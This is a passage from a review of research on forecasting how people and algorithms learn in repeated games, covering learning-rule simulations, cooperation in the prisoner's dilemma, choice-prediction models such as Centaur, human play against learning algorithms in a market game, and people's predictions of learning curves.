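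### Forecasting without access to beliefs

Outside a laboratory, a forecaster can seldom stop a player before every move and ask for a probability. Nyarko and Schotter anticipate this objection and reply that many surveys already ask people what they expect of the economy. Such surveys help with some applications, but they don't supply a player's future beliefs. In Nyarko and Schotter's experiment, players stated a belief just before each choice, which is enough to forecast one step ahead. A free-running forecast from round 20 to round 60 requires 40 beliefs that the player has not formed yet, so the forecaster needs a model of how beliefs change, which Nyarko and Schotter left to future research.

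Outside observers don't look like an adequate substitute. In three of the four replays, Hyndman and colleagues report hit rates between 54% and 59%, compared with the 33% they expect from observers who consider all three moves equally likely. But they counted a hit whenever an observer gave the actual move a probability above one third. Someone who always split the probability evenly between two of the three moves would score 67% against a player choosing at random, so the hit rates are weak evidence of foresight. The hit rate in the fourth replay was 78%, but that pair had settled into equilibrium by round 6, which left little to predict. Observers of the same replay also often changed their beliefs in different directions. If that is typical, the public record of a game isn't enough to reconstruct what a particular player believed.

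Asking players for their beliefs can also change the play a forecaster wants to predict. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found this effect in a repeated game where one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ, but only for the player whose own possible payoffs were very unequal. Asking also made belief-based models fit better, so some of their success may come from the questions. Nyarko and Schotter had earlier checked for such an effect with 26 players who stated no beliefs and found no change in behavior, but the payoffs in their game were less unequal. Among those 26 players, EWA had the lowest error of the remaining models, 0.207. That is a more realistic estimate of the error a forecaster could achieve in this game from the record alone, and it is only 17% below the error of a coin toss.

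### One-step accuracy and simulated populations

In *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) tested the same learning rules both one step ahead and in free-running simulations. Their data came from 864 people who each played one of 12 games for 200 rounds. Each game had two actions per player and a mixed-strategy equilibrium. People played in groups of eight, four in each role, and faced a random group member in the other role every round.

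They compared four rules. Basic reinforcement works as before, without forgetting. In action-sampling, the learner draws a few of the opponents' past moves at random and picks the best reply to that sample. In self-tuning EWA, old attractions fade faster when opponents' recent moves differ from their long-run frequencies. A forgone payoff gets half weight if it was at least as high as the payoff received, and no weight otherwise.

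The fourth rule, *impulse-matching*, is the learning counterpart of the impulse balance equilibrium that did well in the randomly drawn games. After each round, the action that was better against the opponent's move receives an impulse equal to the difference between the two payoffs. The probability of an action is its share of all impulses so far. Before calculating the differences, the rule halves any part of a payoff above the amount the player could have guaranteed, so that losses count twice as much as gains. The rule has no parameters to estimate.

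Chmura and colleagues simulated 500 groups of eight players per game under each rule, starting from random choices, and compared the simulated groups' average behavior with that of the real groups. For the one-step test, they scored each rule's predictions of the real players' choices. The table shows the simulated choices in one game and the rankings over all 12.

| | Column players choosing Left | Row players choosing Up | Rank in simulation | Rank one step ahead |
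|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real players | 79% | 16% | | |
| Impulse-matching | 77% | 16% | 1 | 2 |
| Action-sampling | 76% | 21% | 2 | 4 |
| Reinforcement | 50% | 13% | 3–4 | 3 |
| Self-tuning EWA | 54% | 49% | 3–4 | 1 |

Self-tuning EWA, the best rule for predicting one step ahead, was thus one of the two worst in simulation. Over the 12 games, simulated groups of self-tuning EWA learners missed the real averages by about 20 percentage points per role, compared with about 5 for impulse-matching. Their averages stayed close to 50% in nearly every game. Chmura and colleagues suggest that the artificial players respond to an inaccurate history and so create more inaccurate history for each other, a problem that can't arise in the one-step test.

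Another likely reason is that different information is useful in each test. Impulse-matching and action-sampling use only the opponents' moves, so two players who have faced the same moves get the same forecast. Self-tuning EWA also uses the player's own choices, which helps distinguish individuals but matters less for a group average. This can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement also uses the player's own choices, yet it predicted them less well than impulse-matching did.

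Self-tuning EWA's win at one-step forecasting was also modest. It averaged 0.637 under a scoring rule that gives 1 for a perfect forecast and 0.5 for a constant forecast of 50%. Players repeated their previous choice 74% of the time. Predicting a repeat with certainty, which is the last-value forecast for a single choice, scores only about 0.48 because the rule heavily penalizes confident errors. But a forecaster who always gave a repeat a probability of 74% would have scored 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615. A forecaster who knew only how often players repeat their choices could therefore have achieved most of self-tuning EWA's advantage over the constant 50% forecast.

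Choosing parameters by one-step fit is also risky. For self-tuning EWA, the winning model, the best λ was 0.436 for one-step prediction and 0.2775 for simulation. In Chmura and colleagues' table, the simulation error at 0.436 is about 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.097 for artificial players who learn nothing and toss a fair coin every round. For a long forecast, both the model and its parameters need testing in free-running simulations on held-out data. Chmura and colleagues started all their simulations from round 1 and scored them on group averages, so they did not test whether any model, including the winner, can predict a particular player's endpoint from that player's first rounds.

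## A learning model against machine learning: cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the games so far had a single equilibrium, so equilibrium theory made a definite forecast, though often a wrong one. In the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the theory often allows anything from no cooperation to full cooperation. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder forecast cooperation in this game by simulating learners, and compared their forecasts with those of standard machine learning methods.

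### A game with too many equilibria

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0, the payoffs are:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | 1, 1 | −l, 1 + g |
| Player plays D | 1 + g, −l | 0, 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. In a single round, defecting always gives the higher payoff. In the repeated game, another round with the same partner follows with probability δ. Otherwise the *match* ends and each player gets a new partner. A match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

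Repetition can sustain cooperation because players can punish defection. A player using the strategy *Grim* cooperates until someone defects, then defects for the rest of the match. If both players use Grim, each expects to earn 1/(1 − δ). A player who defects in the first round against Grim earns 1 + g and then nothing. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least g/(1 + g). But always defecting is also an equilibrium for any δ, and the theory gives no reason to expect one over the other. Laboratory behavior fits very poorly with the assumption, which economists often make, that people will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

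A better predictor takes account of doubt about the partner. Suppose half of all partners use Grim and half always defect. Grim then earns 1/(1 − δ) against the first half and −l against the second, while always defecting earns 1 + g and 0. The two strategies do equally well when δ = (g + l)/(1 + g + l). Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder use the distance from this threshold, a measure that Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo proposed in 2011:

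Δ = δ − (g + l)/(1 + g + l)

With g = l = 2, cooperation is an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.67, but Δ is negative until δ reaches 0.8. In the experiments, people cooperated 10.5% of the time when cooperation was not an equilibrium, 18.6% when it was an equilibrium but Δ was negative, and 53.6% when Δ was positive.

### Learning how to open

In the model, a player opens a match by cooperating with probability

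p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β·Δ + e)))

where e is the player's experience, which starts at 0. If V is the player's total payoff from a match, then after the match

e ← e + λ·V  if the player opened with C

e ← e − λ·V  if the player opened with D

This reinforcement model attributes everything that follows the opening move to that move. In later rounds, players cooperate with fixed probabilities that depend only on the previous round: 99.5% after mutual cooperation, 35.5% after one player cooperated and the other defected, and 1.2% after mutual defection. These probabilities are the same for every player in every game, and with α, β and λ they are the model's six parameters.

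Take the game with g = l = 2 and δ = 0.8, so that Δ = 0. With the estimated values α = −0.268 and λ = 0.182, a new player opens with C 43% of the time. If the first match lasts five rounds, that probability changes as follows:

| First match | Payoff V | Chance of opening with C next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate throughout | 5 | 66% |
| Player opens with C, partner with D, then both defect | −2 | 35% |
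| Player opens with D, partner with C, then both defect | 3 | 31% |
| Both defect throughout | 0 | 43% |

The game's parameters have little direct effect on cooperation. Raising Δ from 0 to 0.3 increases cooperation in the very first round of a session only from 43% to 53%. By the last match, learning accounts for about 88% of the predicted variation between games in first-round cooperation.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder model only the opening move as learned because that is where behavior changed. Opening cooperation rose over a session when Δ was above 0.15, fell when Δ was negative, and stayed near 50% in between. People's responses to the previous round hardly varied with the game or with experience, possibly because there is little to gain from adjusting them. In simulations against players who follow the model, a player who never adjusts earns 43.6 per session, one who adjusts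 only the opening earns 54.3, and one who adjusts every response earns 55.4.

To forecast a session, the simulation starts with a population with no experience, pairs the players at random, plays out a match, updates everyone's e and pairs them again. The predicted cooperation rate is the share of C among the simulated choices. This is a free-running forecast with an empty prefix, since it uses none of the session's actual choices. It does use the actual length of each match, which an experimenter would know before the session only by drawing the lengths first. Length matters because the gain from an opening C comes through many later rounds of cooperation, while the gain from an opening D comes at once.

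### The errors of the forecasts

The data came from 17 papers and covered 161 sessions, in which 2,612 people made 232,298 choices. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided the sessions into ten groups and forecast each group with parameters estimated from the other nine. In a harder test, they sorted the games into five classes, mostly by Δ, and forecast each class from the other four. In a third test, they estimated the parameters from the first halves of some sessions and forecast the second halves of others.

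The machine learning methods predicted the cooperation rate from Δ, the payoffs, δ, and the number and lengths of the matches. Lasso is a linear regression that discards weak predictors, support vector regression can fit curved relationships, and boosted trees add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The table shows mean squared errors, again multiplied by 100.

| Forecast | New sessions | New classes of game | Second halves |
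|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every session | 5.17 | 8.85 | 6.95 |
| Linear regression on Δ alone | 1.89 | 2.55 | 2.81 |
| Lasso | 1.43 | 2.67 | 2.84 |
| Support vector regression | 1.49 | 2.35 | 2.82 |
| Boosted trees | 1.47 | 4.54 | 2.54 |
| Learning model | 1.38 | 1.77 | 2.20 |

For new sessions, the learning model's predictions were typically off by 12 points, and its lead over the machine learning methods is not significant. The lead also depends on having information about the match lengths. Fudenberg and Karreskog report in slides for a 2022 talk, also titled *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, that without this information the learning model and the machine learning methods all had an error of 1.58.

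The learning model's advantage is clearer for new classes of game, where it did significantly better than every other method except support vector regression. Boosted trees were nearly as good as the learning model on familiar games, but on new classes they did much worse than a linear regression on Δ. Each session provided only one data point, so the trees had little to learn from, while the learning model's built-in assumptions made up for the lack of data.

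Making the model more complicated did not significantly change its error of 1.38 on new sessions. A version with two types of player had an error of 1.36, and one that also learned how to respond in later rounds had 1.39. Models in which players learn to choose among complete strategies, such as Grim or always defecting, did significantly worse, with errors of 1.75 for the best reinforcement version and 1.91 for the best belief-based version.

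The ranking changes for one-step forecasts. According to the slides, predicting that people would repeat their last choice was right 87.3% of the time in the last third of the matches, compared with 90.4% for the learning model and 93.8% for boosted trees. But models fitted to predict the next choice gave noisy and unstable forecasts of average cooperation. Most choices within a match repeat the one before, so a model can score well without predicting openings accurately. Openings are only 28% of all choices, but they largely determine the rest of the match. Self-tuning experience-weighted attraction was similarly the best rule for predicting one step ahead but one of the worst in simulation.

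### From early play to late play

The second-half test comes closest to forecasting late behavior from early behavior, and the learning model's forecasts were typically off by 15 points. But they used early play from other sessions, so if people in a session had cooperated unusually often in the first half, the forecast for their second half didn't reflect it. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also don't report the error of the last-value forecast, so a skill score can't be calculated.

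A session's first half would probably help predict its second half, because sessions with the same game become more different over time. On the table's scale, the variance between them was 1.45 in the first halves and 1.96 in the second. A forecaster who knows only the game can't predict these differences, so an error of 2.20 leaves little room for improvement without the session's own record. The forecaster could use that record by starting each simulated player with the experience the real player had built up by the midpoint, whereas the published forecasts always start players with none.

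The researchers also ran the model far beyond the length of any experiment, simulating 1,000 groups of 14 players for 10,000 matches in each of six games. Four of them show the pattern:

| Δ | δ | Median cooperation | Middle 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.32 | 0.50 | 1% | 0–4% |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 40% | 0–79% |
| 0.14 | 0.75 | 51% | 18–83% |
| 0.36 | 0.75 | 80% | 54–100% |

At Δ = 0.11, the model predicts almost nothing about an individual group's endpoint, although every simulated player follows the same rule. Part of the spread in endpoints comes from chance in a small group, since the range narrows to 24–60% with 1,000 players instead of 14. Most of the remaining spread comes from the random match lengths. Giving every match its expected length narrows the range further, to 44–49%.

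These long forecasts depend on the model's assumption that experience never fades, so e can keep growing until a player's opening is practically fixed. The data hardly test this assumption. A version in which old experience fades had an error of 1.43 on new sessions, not significantly different from the 1.38 without fading, but the median session had only 21 matches, too few for fading to make much difference. Over 10,000 matches, fading would limit how large e could get, and the two versions could reach very different endpoints.

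### Neural networks and simulated players

Researchers with more data can train neural networks on individual choices. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues collected 87,204 decisions through a phone game. In each round, a bot acting as a travel agent chose one of seven reviews of a hotel and showed the player its text. The player earned a point for going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. Each game had ten rounds, and players faced the same bot again until they reached a target score of 8 to 10 points.

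The researchers trained their networks on data from 210 people who had played against six bots, and tested them on 35 others who had played against six different bots. Each prediction was a one-step forecast based on the true record of the earlier rounds against that bot. A baseline that predicted whatever most earlier readers of the same review had done was right 77.4% of the time. An LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, was right 82.6% of the time.

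Adding simulated players to the training data raised this to 83.6%. A simulated player starts with an equal mix of three rules: go if the bot's recent reviews matched the hotels' quality, go if a language model rates the review highly enough, or choose at random. Each round, on average, about half a percent of these rules' probability shifts to an "oracle" that always chooses correctly. The simulated players therefore improve against any bot. When Shapira and colleagues removed this improvement, the simulated data no longer helped.

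Simulated data are easy to generate and useful alongside human data, but they are a poor replacement for it. An LSTM trained only on simulated players was right 78.6% of the time, barely better than the review-only baseline. Adding one simulated player for each real one produced about 30% of the gain from doubling the number of real players.

Shapira and colleagues emphasize a larger gain, from 53.7% to 60.8%, on the 15% of decisions where differently initialized copies of the original LSTM disagreed. That choice of cases puts the original LSTM at a disadvantage. On decisions where copies of the improved LSTM disagreed, the gain was smaller, from 53.8% to 58.1%. The data also include only people who eventually beat all six of their bots, which leaves out anyone who gave up first. Since the networks always saw the record up to the current round, the study doesn't test whether they could forecast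 how much a player would improve over the next ten games.

### Centaur running on its own choices

Centaur, the language model trained on ten million human choices, is a much larger forecaster of the same kind. Its advantage in one-step forecasts extends to some tasks outside its training data. In one of these, a three-option gambling game, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur gave people's actual choices a geometric average probability of about 66%, compared with 38% for a psychological model and 33% for guessing.

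Their free-running tests compared groups of simulated players with groups of people. The groups had similar average scores in the two-armed gambling task and a similar mix of learning styles in another task. Among both simulated players and people, some repeated whatever had just been rewarded, others planned ahead using the structure of the task, and others did some of both.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) examined how Centaur's behavior changes during a task. In one test, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates switched after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted one step ahead more accurately than Llama, the language model that Binz and colleagues built it from. In free-running simulations, however, Centaur adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it kept choosing the formerly better option to the end. Llama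 adapted more normally, despite its worse one-step predictions. The comparison data came from a simulated reinforcement learner, not from people.

Namazova and colleagues did use human data for the two-armed gambling task. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, and then increasingly choose the better option. Centaur, running freely, reproduced neither pattern. This is compatible with Binz and colleagues' result, since agents can reach similar average scores by different paths. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialized model both at predicting the next choice and in simulation. Centaur made far more errors than people, often by sticking to a rule that had stopped working.

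Other critics doubt that Centaur predicts people by thinking as they do. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* makes one such argument. A shortcut that also works for new people can be enough for one-step forecasts, but it may fail in free-running forecasts if it relies on the record of human choices.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* that even an imperfect simulator can help researchers find better theories. They had AI agents propose theories of how people choose between two products, and used Centaur's simulated choices to decide between the theories. On ten experiments with real people, the best theory had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 for a standard rule that follows the most reliable cue on which the products differ. The theory only had to predict how often people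 chose each product. The participants got no feedback and the trials were independent, so there was no learning to forecast.

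## People playing against learning algorithms

In most of the cases so far, a model forecast the behavior of people who were learning. Economists have also had people play against learning algorithms. A player who can tell where an algorithm is heading can profit from it, so the players' profits give some indication of how well people understand a learner, even though nobody asked them for a forecast.

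Duersch, Kolb and colleagues ran such an experiment, mostly over the internet, and published it in 2010 as *Rage against the machines*. According to their 2008 draft, more than 600 people took part. Each person ran a firm for 40 rounds, and a computer ran the only competing firm. In every round both firms chose how much to produce, and the price fell by 1 for each unit that either of them added. If the person produces q and the computer c, the person earns

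q · (108 − q − c)

Each unit cost 1 to produce and the price could not fall below zero, so no firm could lose more than 1 per unit. The players knew they faced a program with a fixed algorithm, but not which algorithm it used.

Duersch and colleagues used five algorithms. The best-response computer chose the most profitable reply to the person's last output. The fictitious-play computer chose the most profitable reply to the frequencies of all the person's past outputs. The imitating computer copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round. The reinforcement computer followed the proportional rule, but also gave partial credit to outputs up to five units away from the one it had chosen. The trial-and-error computer moved its output by 4 units each round, reversing direction whenever its profit fell. The researchers added some noise to every algorithm except reinforcement, which is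 already random.

### Teaching a computer to produce less

The best response to an output of q is (108 − q)/2. If both firms respond this way, they reach equilibrium at 36 units each, and each earns 36 × 36 = 1,296 per round. A person who holds output at 54 leads the computer to cut its output to 27, and then earns 54 × 27 = 1,458 per round while the computer earns 729.

Economists call this *strategic teaching*, meaning that a player gives up some profit now to change what a learner does later. With the computer at 27, the most profitable output for that one round is 40 or 41, which would earn 1,640. But the computer would respond to 40 by producing 34, and if the person kept maximizing each round's profit, both firms would soon be back at 36. Staying at 54 makes sense for someone who expects the computer to respond, so successful teaching suggests a practical grasp of where the learner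 will end up.

A player's choices are weaker evidence than a stated forecast because the same choices can come from very different expectations. The most successful person against the best-response computer chose 55 in all 40 rounds. This player may have understood how the computer would respond, but 55 is also the midpoint of the permitted range, 0 to 110, and somebody who never looked at the computer's output could have picked it. If this player had written down "27 next round" before each choice, the insight would be clear, and researchers could score the predictions against a last-value forecast.

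Another player used a trick that is much harder to hit on by accident, a repeating cycle of four outputs. Without the noise, it works like this:

| Person's output | Computer's output | Person's profit per unit | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −1 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 38 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 35 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 39 | 1,638 |

This person played the best-response computer three times and left two comments, "tried to trick him" and "tricked him". Flooding the market made the computer produce nothing for a round, and the person then collected high profits while its output recovered. This earned an average of 1,520 per round, compared with 1,458 from producing 54 every round. The best possible cycle (108, 68, 54, 41) earns only 2 points more per round.

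The trick depends on the price floor of zero. If prices could go negative, the flooding round would cost 3,564 instead of 108. Schipper's *Strategic Control of Myopic Best Reply in Repeated Games* shows that in a market where prices can't go negative, the best way to control a best-response player involves a cycle.

Teaching takes much longer when the learner has a long memory. Suppose a person has produced 36 for ten rounds and then switches to 54. In the first round at 54, the computer is still at 36 and the person earns only 972. A best-response computer drops to 27 in the next round, and the person makes up the loss with two rounds at 1,458. A fictitious-play computer (ignoring its starting weights) responds to the average of everything it has seen, which has risen only to 37.6, so it drops only to about 35. The person has to keep producing 54 for 20 rounds before earning 1,296 again.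 They average about 1,227 over the last 30 rounds, less than the 1,296 they would have earned by staying at 36, so teaching this computer is profitable only if the person starts early.

### Profits against the five algorithms

The outputs in the table are averages from the main internet games. The profits compare first-time players' averages with the equilibrium profit of 1,296.

| Computer's rule | People's output | Computer's output | First-timers' profit | Computer's profit |
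|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52 | 28 | just under 1,296 | lower than people's |
| Trial and error | 49 | 32 | just under 1,296 | lower than people's |
| Fictitious play | 46 | 32 | just under 1,296 | lower than people's, but settles above 1,000 |
| Reinforcement | 47 | 36 | clearly lower | lower than people's |
| Imitation | 46 | 48 | less than half as much as in the first three rows | higher than people's |

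People beat four of the five algorithms, but on the first attempt they did so mostly by holding down the computer's profit, and earned no more than the equilibrium profit of 1,296 themselves. People who played again did better, and on average earned more than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play.

Duersch and colleagues define leadership as producing at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Between 13% and 19% of first-time players did this against each of the five computers, including the imitating one, against which it is a very poor strategy. That looks like a habit some people brought with them, so it is weak evidence of what they had noticed. The change among repeat players is better evidence. Leadership rose from 19% to 32% against best response and from 14% to 25% against trial and error, and it stayed level or fell against the other three. Some of this may be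 selection, since people on the internet chose whether to play again, and those who had done well may have been keener to return.

People also played less aggressively when their pay depended on their profits. Internet players competed only for a place on a public high-score list. In the laboratory, first-time players paid according to their profits produced 43 units on average, while those who received a fixed 10 euros produced 48, about as much as people on the internet. Some of the aggressive play online was therefore probably not a calculated attempt to earn more. Players paid for their profits still produced 49 units against the best-response computer and only 38 to 43 against the others, so they were most aggressive where aggression worked fastest. Only 50 people played under these conditions, divided among five computers.

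The best evidence of foresight comes from comparing repeat players with an artificial player that had perfect one-step forecasts. It always knew the computer's next output exactly, noise included, and chose the most profitable reply, but ignored its own influence on later rounds. Repeat players earned more than this artificial player against best response, trial and error, and reinforcement. They can't have predicted the next move better, so they must have benefited from changing the computer's later moves, whether or not they meant to. They earned less than the artificial player against fictitious play, and much less against imitation.

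Teaching also made the people harder to forecast. Duersch and colleagues used the five algorithms to predict each person's next output, and only reinforcement and trial-and-error were more accurate than the last-value forecast. Best response and fictitious play were the least accurate of the five, although they had done best in a similar experiment where people played each other. People produced 9% less than the equilibrium output in that experiment, but 33% more than equilibrium against computers. None of the five algorithms accounts for a player trying to influence the opponent.

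### An unbeatable imitator and a lucky draw

Profit can be a misleading measure of how well a person understands a learner, and the imitating computer shows this best. Both firms earn the same amount per unit, so if the person produces x and the computer y, the person's lead in that round is

(x − y)(108 − x − y) = (54 − y)² − (54 − x)²

The firm whose output is closer to 54 wins the round. If the computer starts at 40 and the person plays 54, the person wins by 14² = 196 points. The computer then copies the 54, and both firms earn nothing from then on.

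Approaching 54 in small steps doesn't help. Each time the person wins a round by moving closer to 54, the computer moves to the same place, and the next lead has to start from there. Without noise, the leads therefore can't add up to more than (54 − 40)² = 196 points, no matter how long the game lasts or how well the person foresees the computer's moves. The price floor only makes some leads smaller. The person could instead accept earning less than the computer. Answering 40 with 34 every round brings in 1,156, against the computer's 1,360. Few people seem to have accepted this, or noticed it. Even the best player against the imitating computer fell short of 1,296, although a rounding error in the program made that computer slightly less aggressive than intended.

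The result led three of the experimenters, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, to a general theorem. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) proves that in a finite symmetric two-player game, an opponent can build up an unlimited lead over an imitator only if the game contains something like rock-paper-scissors, a set of actions in which each one loses to another. In rock-paper-scissors, a person who knows that the computer copies the last winning move can win every round. The imitator is just as predictable in the market game, but knowing what it will do barely helps there, so people's poor results against it are not evidence that they failed to work out what it was doing. Some seem to have worked it out, since 16% of repeat players kept their output at 30 or below for the first five rounds, compared with 1% of first-timers.

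The reinforcement computer poses the reverse problem, because a person could do very well against it without understanding anything. The computer had 110 possible outputs, each with a starting propensity of 78, for a total of 8,580. Suppose it produces 40 and earns 1,000. The propensity of 40 then rises by 1,000, and those of its neighbors rise by 5,000 combined. This raises the chance that the next output is within five units of 40 from 10% to 47%. A few early draws can therefore determine which outputs the computer favors for the rest of the game, much as in Pólya's urn.

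The person with the highest score played against a reinforcement computer that had become stuck at an output of around 10. The best reply to 10 is 49, which earns 2,401, and this player averaged 2,117 over the game. It was their first attempt, and their version of the game showed them only the previous round. They described their method with a German phrase for "rule of thumb". Nine of the ten best scores came from games against the reinforcement computer, even though people on average did worse against it than against best response, trial and error or fictitious play.

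Once such a computer is stuck, it is easy to forecast, but not everyone took advantage of that. One person played against a computer that had settled at about 27 and kept producing 27 too, so each earned 1,458. By moving up to 40 or 41, the person would have earned about 1,640, and a computer so firmly settled would have been slow to react.

### Games with two actions

Other experiments found much less adjustment to the opponent. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) had pairs of people play one of two games, each with two actions per player and a single mixed-strategy equilibrium. They fitted Erev and Roth's extended reinforcement model and experience-weighted attraction to the results, then had new people play the same games against the fitted algorithms. In most conditions, people's choice frequencies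 against either algorithm did not differ significantly from those against a person.

When a person chose one action more often than in equilibrium, the algorithm systematically shifted toward the best reply, but too weakly to earn significantly more. The fitted parameters gave the algorithms long memories, so a single round hardly changed their choice probabilities. People earned significantly more than the algorithms in the same role in two of the six conditions. Shachat and Swarthout attribute this mainly to the randomness in the algorithms' choices, not to superior human play.

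The kind of game may explain this. In the market game, a person can exploit several of the algorithms by picking a high output and sticking to it. In a game with only a mixed-strategy equilibrium, no action is safe to repeat, so a person has to switch just before the learner adapts, which requires a better forecast.

People have exploited learning algorithms in experiments. Shachat and Swarthout review several that used constant-sum games with a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Messick found in 1967 that people earned substantially more against fictitious play than they could have guaranteed themselves. Coricelli found in 2001 that people won significantly more often against fictitious play than against other people. In 2008, Spiliopoulos had people play against several versions of fictitious play, including some with shorter memories and some that searched for patterns in the person's choices.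 The algorithms followed their rule 80% of the time and played the equilibrium mixture otherwise. People could generally exploit them, and played differently depending on which one they faced.

So the type of game can't be the whole explanation. Unlike Shachat and Swarthout's algorithms, fictitious play has no randomness in its choices, so it tends to repeat one action for a long stretch before switching, and a person can notice such streaks. A change in a learner's probability from 50% to 55% is barely noticeable. A person who always guesses the learner's favored action would guess correctly in about 55 rounds out of 100 instead of 50, but luck alone varies that number by a standard deviation of about 5. In the market game, by contrast, a switch from 36 to 54 makes the best-response computer cut its output by 9 units in the next round, with noise of only about 2 units.

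The reward for noticing is small in the first case as well, and the experiments don't separate this from the difficulty of noticing. Shachat and Swarthout had earlier studied people's play against computers with a fixed mixture of two actions. People began to move toward the best reply only when the mixture differed from the equilibrium value of two thirds by more than 15%. Many then chose the best reply every time. A larger deviation is easier to see and more profitable to exploit, so either could be why people responded to it.

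Messick's experiment gives the most direct evidence on how quickly the learner responds, because he varied the algorithm's memory within the same game. People earned even more when fictitious play used only the last five rounds than when it used all of them. A learner with a short memory responds faster to what the person has just done, which makes it easier to steer.

Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, looked for signs of foresight in people's choices as well as in their earnings. Their two-action game gives both players the same expected payoff in equilibrium, but Player 2 has to choose the action with the largest possible prize less often than the other. The researchers fitted three kinds of model to each person. One learns only from rewards, another is fictitious play, and the third, the *influence model*, also estimates how the person's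 own choices will change the opponent's behavior. When people played each other, the influence model or a similarly sophisticated one best fitted about two thirds of them, and the reward-based model best fitted fewer than 10%.

In a further experiment, people played one block of rounds against fictitious play and another against the influence model. The reward-based learner was an opponent only in simulations. People's choices showed a similar range of sophistication to those of people who had played other people, with a trend toward more sophistication against the algorithms. Yet their performance did not differ significantly from that group's in either role. This seems to conflict with Coricelli's earlier result on fictitious play, but the new experiment compared different groups of people and could have missed a modest gain.

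More sophisticated play also did not always earn more points. When people played each other, the Player 2s whose choices looked most sophisticated came closest to equilibrium and lost the least ground to their opponents, but they did not earn significantly more than other Player 2s. Their point totals alone would not have shown that they understood their opponents, if that is what the model detected.

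## People predicting a beginner's learning curve

Psychologists have asked people to predict how a human beginner will progress, whereas the people who exploited learning algorithms for profit never had to state a prediction. In some experiments participants predicted a stranger's progress, and in others their own.

### A stranger's fifty tosses

Zhang, McDougle and Leonard (2022), in *Thinking about doing*, asked people how a first-time player would do at Lollitoss, a computer game they designed. A lollipop slides back and forth along the bottom of the screen. The player presses one key to stop it below a target and holds down another to toss it upward. A hold of about 1.4 seconds is ideal, and a hold under 1.1 or over 1.7 seconds misses the target. Fifty learners made 50 tosses each, and the error of a toss was its distance from the bullseye.

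For 44 of the 49 learners whose results the researchers could fit, an exponential curve described the errors better than a straight line:

error = a · exp(−b · trial) + c

Here c is the error that remains after long practice, a is the error that practice can remove, and b is the rate of learning. Each toss removes the same share of the removable error that is left. At the learners' average b of 0.48, each toss removed 38% of it, so the removable error halved about every one and a half tosses.

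Another 50 people predicted a beginner's tosses without having played. They had tried the keys once, with no target on the screen. For 19 of the 50 tosses, they clicked where they thought the lollipop would land, without having to draw a curve or name a number. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same equation to the clicks, and the exponential curve fit better than the straight line for 37 of 49 forecasters. A further group used sliders to give the probability of landing in each part of the target, and the exponential curve fit better for 40 of 49.

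The forecasters thus expected fast gains that level off, as happened in reality, but their curves had the wrong parameters. The distances are in pixels:

| | Learners | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Removable error, a | 363 | 179 |
| Rate of learning, b | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Remaining error, c | 79 | 26 |
| Average error over the game | 96 | 58 |

Forecasters expected the beginner to start closer to the bullseye, improve more slowly and end up closer too. The rate of improvement is the least certain of these estimates because it depends heavily on three clicks, the predictions for tosses 1 to 3. The next prediction was for toss 10, when less than 1% of the removable error was left, based on the learners' average parameters.

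The result on shape is also limited to forecasters who predicted some improvement. Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude the others, who made up 4 of 54 people in the clicking experiment and 13 of 63 in the slider experiment. They likewise excluded 5 of 55 learners who didn't improve. People who expect a beginner to improve usually expect the right kind of curve, but the straight line it was compared with is a fairly weak alternative.

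### What a first try does to a self-forecast

In *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) had people forecast their own learning. In their first experiment, 48 people traced a star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror, and had to start again whenever they touched a boundary. They predicted how many stars they would complete in each of four five-minute rounds, first after reading the instructions, again after two minutes of practice, and then after every round. Accurate predictions could earn them more money.

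| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars completed | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 17.3 |
| Forecast before trying | 8.5 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| Forecast after two minutes | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Forecast after round 1 | | 8.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Forecast after round 2 | | | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Forecast after round 3 | | | | 17.3 |

Two minutes of practice improved people's average forecast for round 1 but made their average forecasts for all the later rounds worse. Even after a full round, their forecasts for the remaining rounds were still worse than the ones they had made before practicing. Measured against a last-value forecast of 5.8 stars, the average predictions made after round 1 have a skill of 0.41 over the remaining rounds, whereas the same people's predictions from before any practice would have scored 0.75.

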